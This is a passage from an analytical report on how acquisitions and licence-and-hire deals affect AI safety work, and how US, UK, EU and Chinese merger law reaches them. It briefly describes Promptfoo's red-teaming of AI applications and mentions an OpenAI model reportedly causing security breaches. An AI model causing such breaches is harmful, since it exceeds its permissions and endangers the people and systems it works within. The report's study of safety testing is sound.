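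The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could protect the leaders' profits even if it also made AI safer. But the race models predict that companies worried about a catastrophe would ask for common rules too, so the request is weak evidence of their motives. The design of an exemption would matter more. An exemption would be harder to use as cover for a cartel if it applied only to safety measures, put an outside body in charge of enforcement and gave smaller developers a say.

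Refusing every exemption could also make mergers more attractive. Two developers that agree to slow down risk a lawsuit, but if they merged with the authorities' approval, one chief executive could slow both projects without anyone else's agreement. The merger would be much harder to reverse than an agreement, and it could eliminate one of the two developers' safety methods.

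## What happens to safety work when its developer is taken over?

No large statistical study seems to have examined what happens to safety work after a takeover, so the evidence comes from individual cases and comparisons between companies. Google's purchase of DeepMind is the longest-running case. DeepMind's safety research grew under Google, but its founders gained little of the legal protection they had sought. Ratings of safety practice are not clearly linked to ownership. The two highest-rated developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are independent, but so is the lowest-rated, Mistral. The variety of safety approaches may shrink most when a frontier developer buys a small company that tests or studies models from across the industry.

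### DeepMind's safeguards

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. The founders hoped to build AGI and wanted safeguards as part of the sale. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Co-founder Demis Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms also ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology.

The board may have had considerable formal powers. According to 9to5Google's summary of an article in the magazine *1843*, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Under its reported terms, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, and the board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Much of this account comes from one unnamed person.

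There is little sign that the board ever used such powers. Three years after the sale, DeepMind would not tell The Guardian who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes one meeting, held at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans, and Hassabis felt double-crossed when they then helped start OpenAI as a competitor.

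Hassabis had hoped to make AI safer by uniting the best developers in one team. DeepMind's sale to Google had nearly the opposite effect, because distrust of Google was one of Musk's reasons for backing OpenAI, and former OpenAI researchers later founded Anthropic. Other rich backers would probably have entered the field anyway as AI improved. Still, a merger meant to reduce the number of competing developers can provoke people to start new ones.

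DeepMind's managers also spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form used by non-profit groups. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The managers probably would not have negotiated for so long if they had thought the original agreement protected them.

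A smaller experiment also failed. In 2016 DeepMind set up an outside panel to examine its work with British hospitals. Two years later Google moved most of that work into its own health division, and the panel closed. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists the panel and OpenAI's non-profit board among several failed attempts to govern AI. OpenAI's board failed without a takeover, so ownership by a big company can't be the only reason such arrangements fail.

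The same is true of military work. Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI also reversed their bans on military uses, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

### What DeepMind gained

Google paid for a great deal of safety research. In 2017 researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI showed how to train an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Developers later used this method to make chatbots more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for studying what happens inside Google's open Gemma 2 models. Making the tools took more than a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and few independent safety groups could have paid for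 that much.

The Future of Life Institute also credits Google DeepMind with strong watermarks for AI-generated content and a broader policy on severe risks, which now covers manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of unreleased models. But the institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google, if any, can stop a release that senior executives want. An independent board with legal powers over AGI would have made that clear.

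The research might also become less available to others. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months so that competitors could not use them. Safety research on a company's own models can also reveal commercial secrets, so the company might delay publishing it for the same reason.

DeepMind therefore gained resources and lost the prospect of controlling its most dangerous technology. So far the gain looks larger, because other developers have used the research and nobody has had to decide what to do with an AGI. The loss would matter most if DeepMind's researchers wanted to hold back a system that Google wanted to sell. Even then, it may not be fair to compare the outcome with an independent DeepMind, because the laboratory had little income of its own and Facebook had also discussed buying it.

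### Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI

In July 2023 Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. They promised to test models for dangers before release, involve outside experts in the testing, and share information about risks. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available. After Microsoft hired almost all its staff, Inflection stopped trying to build such models, so those promises covered little of its later work.

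Inflection nevertheless signed another set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the deal, agreeing to publish a policy for handling severe risks. By late 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had counted 12 companies with such policies, and Inflection was not one of them.

Microsoft had signed both sets of commitments, and it published its own policy in February 2025. Inflection's former staff therefore moved to a company that had made the same commitments. The deal mainly removed a separate group that might have interpreted them differently.

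Character.AI's most serious known problem began before its deal with Google. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, two months after the deal. Other families brought similar cases.

The deal's effect on users' safety is hard to judge. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. The lawsuits are enough to explain both steps, but the company had also lost the researchers who knew its technology best, and it now depends on models that other developers trained.

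Google said it had no part in designing or running Character.AI's service. A federal judge let claims against Google go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with several families. As a result, these cases will not establish how far a company is responsible for harm from a startup's product when it hires the startup's leaders and licenses its technology. If buyers can hire a startup's staff without becoming liable for its product, they have less reason to care whether that product is safe.

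Scale AI had a different role in safety. It prepared training data and also ran a laboratory that tested other companies' models and published rankings. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, authorised Scale as an outside evaluator of AI models.

Scale continued to publish tests after Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. That October, it helped the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, introduce the Remote Labor Index, which measures how well AI agents do paid freelance projects. But Summer Yue, who had led Scale's safety research, moved to Meta to work on alignment, and Scale was now partly owned by a competitor of companies whose models it ranked.

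This conflict of interest is more serious for Scale than it would be for some testers, because Scale keeps many of its test questions secret. Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it means everyone must trust whoever holds the questions. Meta's stake further reduced Scale's independence, which was already limited because Scale sold data to several of the developers it tested.

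### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

The interpretability company Goodfire builds tools for finding out why a model behaves as it does. Goodfire says its platform, Ember, works across a wide range of AI models. Anthropic is one of the company's investors.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion, which is reported on the comparison page *Goodfire vs OpenAI*.

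The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata argues that most individual neurons in a network have one understandable function, whereas the standard view is that they mix unrelated concepts. OpenAI might therefore have gained an approach that few others were pursuing, although Anthropic researchers have since reported similar findings.

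According to reporting described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. On 16 November OpenAI announced that Goodfire researchers would work inside the company anyway, where they will study the inner workings of its models, look for problems during training, and publish some of what they learn. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will carry out assessments at OpenAI under the same programme.

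Goodfire can work on OpenAI's models without giving up its other customers. A sale to OpenAI might have given it deeper access and more computing power, but OpenAI could then have kept the best tools to itself. Anthropic would probably have managed without them, because it has a large interpretability team of its own. Smaller developers and outside researchers would have lost more.

However, a company can work inside a developer without belonging to it and still not be an independent inspector. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's assessments is its own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Apollo Research has stronger terms. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo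 can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

These terms matter because an independent tester can depend on a developer for access, income or both. In the survey for its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial and governance ties to outside testers, and whether the testers depended on them commercially. A takeover is the extreme case, because the tester then works entirely for the company whose models it tests.

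### Can rivals trust Promptfoo?

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the purchase of Promptfoo, a smaller company whose software sends hostile prompts to an AI application to test whether it leaks data, misuses its tools or breaks its rules. OpenAI did not disclose the price. PitchBook data put Promptfoo's value at $119 million after its last funding round, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026).

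Promptfoo had only 23 employees, but its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in their announcement of the sale, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, that more than 350,000 developers had used its software, 130,000 of them in a typical month. They promised to keep the software open source and to support models from many providers. OpenAI (2026) also said it would continue the open-source project while building the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents.

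Rivals can therefore still use the tool and inspect its code, and they could develop their own copy if OpenAI neglected the project. TinyFish points out that copying the code is much easier than replacing the project's 248 contributors and matching its use in large companies. Anyone trying to replace Hugging Face would have the same difficulty.

Even people who use Promptfoo may have reason to doubt its results. By default, it uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5, to judge whether a response to a hostile prompt was unsafe. If two models each gave 100 unsafe responses in a test, and the judge detected 95 of one model's but only 85 of the other's, the second model would wrongly look safer. A judge might miss more failures in models from its own family because they share its blind spots, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

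This problem predates OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, because the default judge was already an OpenAI model. Users can check results with a different model. But OpenAI now has a say in what the tool looks for, how quickly it adds new attacks, and which providers get support first. TinyFish notes that OpenAI had announced no barrier between the open-source project and its own product. A company that must show a regulator an independent test might also need another tool, even if Promptfoo's results are accurate.

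Customers have alternatives to Promptfoo. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that companies using models from several developers will prefer a neutral tester, and lists Protect AI, SPLX and Noma among the options. Larger security companies bought Protect AI and SPLX in 2025, but those buyers do not make frontier models, so they have less reason to favour one developer. The market therefore looks able to cope with the loss of Promptfoo's neutrality.

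It would be more worrying if frontier developers bought many such companies. By October 2026 OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes security flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. Each purchase may make OpenAI's products safer but leave fewer outsiders with the skill to check them.

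### Do independent developers have better safety practices?

The newest index from the Future of Life Institute allows a rough comparison of developers by ownership. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They converted letter grades into numbers, with an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0. The table also shows the previous scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the grades for two of the six areas. "Governance" covers a company's legal structure and protection for whistleblowers, while "existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks.

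| Developer | Ownership | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.67 | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | 2.08 | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | Big tech company | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Independent | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
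| xAI | Part of SpaceX | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Backed by a hedge fund | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Independent | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

If DeepSeek counts as independent, the five independent developers score almost the same as the other four, averaging 1.32 and 1.21. The gap is much larger among American developers, where Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47 and the three that belong to larger companies average 1.33. But two independent developers are too few for a general rule, and Google DeepMind's score is closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's.

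Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is largest in governance. This makes sense because part of the grade depends on enforceable commitments to put safety before profit, which a subsidiary cannot easily make while its parent controls it. Independence makes a stronger structure possible, but a company still has to choose one. OpenAI, which the reviewers criticised for letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisers, scored only slightly better than Google DeepMind.

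The index also contains one rough comparison of a developer before and after a takeover. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 after SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026. This is weak evidence about takeovers in general, because Elon Musk controlled both companies and so remained in charge. For the first time since the index began, xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence.

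Ownership seems to have made little difference to whether developers kept their safety commitments when these became inconvenient. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. If all four companies felt the same pressure from competitors, keeping another startup independent would not have reduced that pressure.

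The scores measure what companies disclose more reliably than what they do. The institute cannot check most company claims, and the reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. Some indicators also reward cooperation with the institute, so a company could lose marks on them even if it is careful in private. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

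### How different are the developers' approaches?

A takeover reduces variety in safety work only if the developers were doing different things, and published safety policies are already much alike. METR compared the 12 policies and found that most had largely the same parts: they name abilities that would make a model dangerous, commit the company to testing for them, and describe the security and safeguards it would then require. The 12 companies included big tech companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia and independent developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

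The policies also share weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute recommended measurable danger thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Vague thresholds that lead one company to release a dangerous model could lead the others to do the same.

Technical methods overlap too. Most developers train models on human or AI judgements of their answers, and several rely on interpretability or on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The institute's reviewers questioned this reliance because "detection is not prevention". Some methods differ. For example, Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, and OpenAI makes broader use of outside testers. But because of the overlap, losing one large developer might remove fewer safety methods than the number of developers suggests.

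Small specialists such as Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce can add more variety to safety research than their size suggests, because each concentrates on questions that a developer might neglect or prefer not to ask. If one of them were taken over, its published methods would remain available, but it might no longer be free to choose which developers' models it applies them to.

The companies available for comparison are also an unusual group. The index covers developers with highly capable models and a few others kept for continuity or regional balance. It therefore leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, three of the main buyers, and startups such as Inflection and Adept that stopped competing to build leading models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, so their company would probably have scored well under many owners. Founders who care about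 safety may also be more reluctant to sell, which would make independence look more beneficial than it is. Including DeepMind biases the comparison the other way. It asked for an ethics board when it was sold, which few startups do, so its record is probably better than that of a typical acquired developer.

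## Can merger review reach these deals under existing law?

Existing law works reasonably well for ordinary purchases of large startups, but much less well for licence-and-hire deals. Officials in the UK, Germany and the European Union concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, yet none stopped it. No US court seems to have decided whether a deal of this kind counts as an acquisition. China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of an AI startup, but under its foreign investment rules, not competition law.

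### Why market shares are a poor guide

The usual index of market concentration is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, so a merger raises it by twice the product of the merging companies' shares. If a company with 30% of a market buys one with 1%, the index rises by 2 × 30 × 1, or 60 points. In their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, so this purchase would not trigger the presumption.

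| Buyer's share | Startup's share | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 1% | 60 |
| 30% | 2% | 120 |
| 60% | 1% | 120 |

A startup with no sales adds nothing to the market concentration index, however promising it is. Adept had not released a product to the public before its deal with Amazon, so even a monopolist could have bought it without changing the index.

The index can also overstate a small deal's effect on competition. The CMA estimated that Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, with Inflection's Pi contributing less than five percentage points. If Pi had 1%, the deal would have raised the index by 118 to 138 points, enough to trigger the US presumption. But that combined share counts ChatGPT as Microsoft's, and the CMA found that Pi put little competitive pressure on ChatGPT or Microsoft's own chatbot.

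Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the US agencies may challenge a merger that removes a likely future competitor or entrenches a dominant company. They then have to convince a judge that their prediction is sound. In 2023 the FTC failed to stop Meta from buying Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app. The FTC argued that Meta would otherwise have built its own app, making the deal a reverse killer acquisition. The judge accepted that this kind of argument could succeed, but required evidence that Meta's entry was clearly more likely than not.

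That is a demanding standard for AI startups. A company with a one-in-five chance of becoming a major rival would fall well short of it, although losing that company could do a lot of harm.

### United States

The US agencies can sue over a deal of any size, whether or not the companies had to report it. But section 7 of the Clayton Act covers only acquisitions of a company's shares or assets. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to report deals in advance starting at $133.9 million, also covers only these acquisitions.

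A licence-and-hire deal splits an acquisition into parts that are hard to fit into either law. The startup's shares stay with their owners. Employees are not property and can resign. The FTC has long treated an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, because only the buyer can then use the technology, but it does not treat a non-exclusive licence that way. *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), by the law firm Torys, describes the company left behind as "effectively a shell company", even though it still owns its technology.

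The government has a reasonable argument that Section 7 covers these deals. The section applies to "any part of the assets", and the most valuable thing an AI startup has may be its team's shared know-how. Nvidia accounted for the Groq deal as the purchase of a business, which would help to show that it bought more than a licence. But Stanciuc notes that antitrust law focuses mostly on changes in who controls a company, and a non-exclusive licence does not change control. The government would therefore have to show that the licence and the hiring together had the effect of a merger.

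A federal rule also bars companies from structuring a deal to avoid notification. If they do, the agencies can disregard the structure and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The buyer's purpose therefore matters. Having no use for the startup's products would be an innocent reason to choose a licence. But if a company said it chose a licence to get the engineers quickly, that could suggest it was avoiding merger review, because the waiting period for review is often the main delay in a purchase.

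Even proof of a bad motive may not be enough. If the buyer wanted only the staff and the right to use some code, the deal may in substance be hiring and a licence. The agencies would still have to show that these amounted to an acquisition of assets.

#### The FTC's statements

Mark Meador, an FTC official, said on 15 January 2026 that the agency can examine a talent deal even if the companies never reported it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, told Bloomberg Television that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they were not a way around merger review (Bloomberg Law, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026).

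Ferguson did not think a single rule could define when hiring becomes an acquisition, but said the FTC might issue guidance. In *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, the law firm Mintz thought it unclear whether this would lead to formal action, given the Trump administration's generally deregulatory approach to AI. No guidance seems to have followed so far.

In March, Meador was more specific about why these deals could be harmful. "A potential rival disappears", Meador said, just as it does when a large company buys a small, innovative one (MLex, 2026). Meador encouraged other companies to tell the FTC about such deals and stressed that it protects the confidentiality of those who complain. Complaints are important because the agencies may otherwise learn about an unreported deal only from the press.

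Meador also answered the argument that founders need to be able to sell, saying they can list their company on a stock exchange or sell it to a company that does not already lead the market. Both routes are open in principle, but they are harder for a startup that needs billions of dollars of computing power, because few buyers outside big tech can supply it.

#### The Groq inquiry

The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq is the most important test of the reporting rules so far. The inquiry began shortly after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, and the department has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could fine Nvidia if it finds the company mishandled the deal, but is unlikely to try to undo it, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

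A fine alone would hardly deter Nvidia. The maximum penalty for failing to report a deal was $53,088 a day in January 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq. At that rate, a year of violation would cost about $19 million, roughly 0.1% of the $17 billion price that Nvidia gave. A buyer that expected merger review to delay a deal by several months might be willing to pay that much to avoid the delay.

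A finding that Nvidia should have reported the deal could matter more than a fine. If Nvidia had to accept that finding, other buyers' lawyers would probably advise them to report similar deals, and the agencies would then see those deals before the engineers moved. A settlement in which Nvidia paid but admitted nothing would have less effect.

#### The FTC's loss against Meta

When the agencies challenge a deal years after it closes, the market may have changed. In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had reviewed both deals and let them go ahead. It brought the case under the law on monopolies, so it had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly when the case reached trial in 2025.

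In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, largely because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling did not decide whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp harmed competition at the time, but it shows the risk of allowing a deal and planning to challenge any monopoly later. A similar case about AI could be even harder to win, since the models and leading companies might change several times before trial.

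The agencies can also challenge a completed acquisition under section 7, which does not require them to prove a monopoly, and they have won such cases. In 2013 the FTC sued St. Luke's, an Idaho hospital group that had taken over a large doctors' practice, and a court ordered the two to separate. The case is encouraging for regulators because the value of a doctors' practice lies mostly in its staff. But the doctors could go back to a local practice with their existing patients, whereas Groq's former engineers would return to a company that might no longer have the money or the current designs to use them.

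The US agencies learn in advance about large purchases of shares or assets and can ask a court to block them. They have no reliable way to learn about a licence-and-hire deal before it happens. They could challenge one afterwards, as an acquisition or under the Sherman Act as an agreement that restricts competition. A court could cancel a licence or order a buyer to share technology, but it could not make engineers return to their old employer.

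### United Kingdom

Companies do not have to report mergers in the UK, so a buyer gains little by arguing that its deal did not require a report. The CMA looks for deals itself, and its merger intelligence staff identified Microsoft's deal with Inflection for investigation after it was completed. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal is completed or its main facts become public, whichever is later.

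UK law also defines the target of a merger more broadly. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger occurs when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise can be just part of a business's activities, and it does not have to be a company or include any particular kind of asset.

The CMA still had to distinguish an enterprise from "bare assets", such as equipment or staff that a company could acquire separately to expand its own business. It relied on a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a ferry company that had closed and dismissed its crews. Eurotunnel bought the ships, and many of the former employees returned to work on them. The Supreme Court agreed that what Eurotunnel acquired could be an enterprise. The test is whether the buyer gained something extra because the assets had previously worked together, so that some of the old business could continue.

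Microsoft argued that Inflection's business had not continued. It described that business as an AI studio with two closely linked parts: a free consumer chatbot that demonstrated the technology, and a service for companies that would eventually pay for it. Microsoft had not taken over either part, and Inflection still decided what to do with both.

The CMA answered that Microsoft needed to acquire only part of Inflection's activities. It found that the team had continued Inflection's consumer AI work at Microsoft, even though the product was now Copilot. It considered the team and its know-how enough to constitute an enterprise without the licence. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA's guidance already allowed for this, but that the CMA had not previously applied it to this kind of acqui-hire.

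This reasoning could apply to many licence-and-hire deals, but probably not all. Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, whereas Google took about one in six of Windsurf's staff and left behind a product that Cognition bought soon afterwards. It would therefore be harder to show that Windsurf's business had continued inside Google.

#### How the CMA dealt with Inflection's small size

A deal must also meet a size threshold. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used the share of supply test instead. That test requires that the two enterprises supply the same kind of product and together account for at least 25% of its UK supply, and that the deal increase the buyer's share. The CMA can choose any reasonable way to measure these shares.

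The CMA measured share of supply by website visits in the month before the deal. Microsoft objected that the employees it had hired did not own or offer a chatbot, so they had no share to add. The CMA attributed Pi's share to them because it best reflected what the team had built. It also counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the grounds that a 2019 investment had given Microsoft "material influence", the lowest level of control in UK merger law, over OpenAI.

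The CMA had considerable freedom to bring Microsoft's deal with Inflection within its powers, but it still cleared the deal in September 2024. To begin a full investigation, it needed to find only a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. It did not find one in either chatbots or foundation models, partly because competitors could easily copy the features of Pi, Inflection's chatbot, if customers came to value them. Because the standard is low, the clearance is fairly strong evidence that losing Pi did little harm to competition.

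The CMA's decision lists safety, along with response time and efficiency, among the measures for assessing a foundation model. That gives some support to treating a merger's effect on safety as an effect on quality. However, both of the CMA's theories of harm concerned the loss of a competing supplier, not the loss of a separate approach to safety.

#### Partnerships with AI laboratories

The CMA has also examined large companies' investments in AI laboratories and decided that none of the main ones gave it grounds for a merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had not gained enough influence over the French developer Mistral, nor Google over Anthropic. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the size thresholds.

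In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (March 2025), the CMA decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to the next level, de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that important terms of the partnership changed during the inquiry, possibly in response to it.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI helped the CMA review the Inflection deal, because it raised Microsoft's share of chatbots. But the same influence prevented a review of the OpenAI partnership, because Microsoft had acquired it too long ago. A company that increases its influence gradually may avoid review, especially if it first invests in a laboratory that nobody yet considers important.

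Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has a sufficient connection to the UK. The two companies do not have to sell the same product. The rule could therefore cover the purchase of a startup with no sales, provided that the startup has staff or some other activity in the UK.

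The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can learn about a licence-and-hire deal from the news and order the companies to stop integrating while it investigates. It can block a deal or require a sale afterwards, as it did when it made Meta sell the image library Giphy. Undoing a licence-and-hire deal like Microsoft's with Inflection would be much harder, because the CMA could not order a company to sell its employees.

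### European Union

The European Commission decides which mergers to review mainly by the companies' turnover. Normally, at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million in EU turnover. Many valuable AI startups, including Hugging Face, earn far less.

For several years the Commission tried to close this gap with Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer a deal to it. It encouraged countries to refer even deals that were too small for review under their own laws. The test case was the US genetics company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which was developing blood tests for cancer and had no turnover anywhere. France referred the deal, and five other countries joined the request.

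Illumina completed the purchase without waiting for approval. The Commission fined it €432 million and ordered it to undo the deal, as Legal Dive reported. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have accepted the case, because the countries could not have reviewed the deal under their own laws. The judges called notification thresholds "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty" for companies (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024)). The ruling removed the basis for the fine, but Illumina had already separated from Grail.

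#### How the EU lost the Inflection case

The ruling came two weeks before the Commission had to decide whether to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. In July 2024 the Commission had invited countries to refer the deal, and seven did. All seven withdrew their requests after the ruling, and the Commission closed the case without a decision.

The Commission nevertheless explained why it considered the deal a merger, in a statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. It said Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and foundation models. It also noted that Inflection had announced a switch to its AI studio business on the same day, and took this as a sign that Inflection had given up its old business. Microsoft, by contrast, had presented the studio to the CMA as the business that stayed with Inflection.

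The Dutch competition authority, one of the seven, worried that Microsoft had removed an innovative new competitor and said that Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time (ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*). The CMA's figures show much weaker growth in the UK. A full EU investigation might have explained the difference, but it might well have ended in clearance too.

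Germany came closest to having jurisdiction. Since 2017 it has been able to review deals worth more than €400 million even when the target has little turnover, and the law firm Noerr counts about 130 cases under this rule, mostly in technology and drugs. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, concluded in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that the Inflection deal was a merger and exceeded the threshold. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users.

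This requirement is a particular problem when the target is a young AI company. A laboratory can be worth billions of dollars because of what it may develop, long before it has many customers in any one European country. Under the German test, the authority may have to wait to review an acquisition until the startup has succeeded in Germany, when buying it would do more harm.

#### Nvidia's challenge over Run:ai

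Some countries can still refer small deals to the European Commission because they have call-in powers, which let them review deals below their usual thresholds. Italy used this power in 2024 when Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, a chip-software startup. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, according to EU Reporter. Italy referred the deal to the Commission, which cleared it.

Nvidia sued even though it had permission to buy Run:ai. A successful challenge would make it harder for the Commission to review its later purchases. Nvidia argues that the Italian power is so vague and dependent on officials' discretion that the referral violated the principles in the Illumina ruling. It also argues that Italy made the request too late (Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025)).

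Nvidia's argument about legal certainty has some force, because a company cannot easily tell in advance whether an authority will call in its deal. The Court of Justice criticised this kind of uncertainty in its Illumina ruling, but that case was about countries that had no power to review the deal themselves, whereas Italy had the power to review Nvidia's. At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*).

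The EU's General Court is due to rule in Nvidia's case on 16 December 2026, according to an MLex report that Bologa cites. If Nvidia wins, countries could still call in deals for review but might be unable to refer them to the Commission. Geoffrey Gray, an Irish competition official, said this would create a "huge headache", with several authorities reviewing the same deal at different times (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*).

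Even if Nvidia loses, the Commission's powers will still depend on which countries choose to act. Nine EU countries had call-in powers in June 2026. Gray said nearly all of them, except Italy, had used the power only once. This suggests that companies' fears of constant intervention are exaggerated, but also that the powers have so far brought few small technology deals under review.

After a deal closes, national authorities can also challenge it as an abuse of a dominant position, even if it fell below the thresholds. The Court of Justice held this in a 2023 case brought by the French company Towercast. Authorities must first show that the buyer was already dominant, which would be easier for Nvidia in AI chips than for Google or Meta in AI models.

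The EU therefore learns automatically about deals between companies with high turnover, and about some expensive deals through Germany and Austria, which also have thresholds based on price. For other deals, it relies on a country with call-in powers noticing in time. Once the Commission has jurisdiction, it can block a merger or order the companies to undo it. The Commission considered the Inflection deal a merger, which suggests it would use those powers on licence-and-hire deals too, but no court has yet tested that view.

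### China

China has intervened more forcefully than any Western authority in a big tech purchase of an AI startup. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding, reportedly for $2 billion or more. Manus began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore before the deal.

In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, prohibited the sale and told the parties to undo it.

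The Manus case is a poor model for competition authorities. China reviewed the deal as a foreign investment, so officials did not have to define a market or show that Manus would have become a serious rival to Meta. They were concerned about losing Chinese technology and talent to a foreign company. That reasoning would not stop a large Chinese company from buying Manus, even if that deal reduced competition more.

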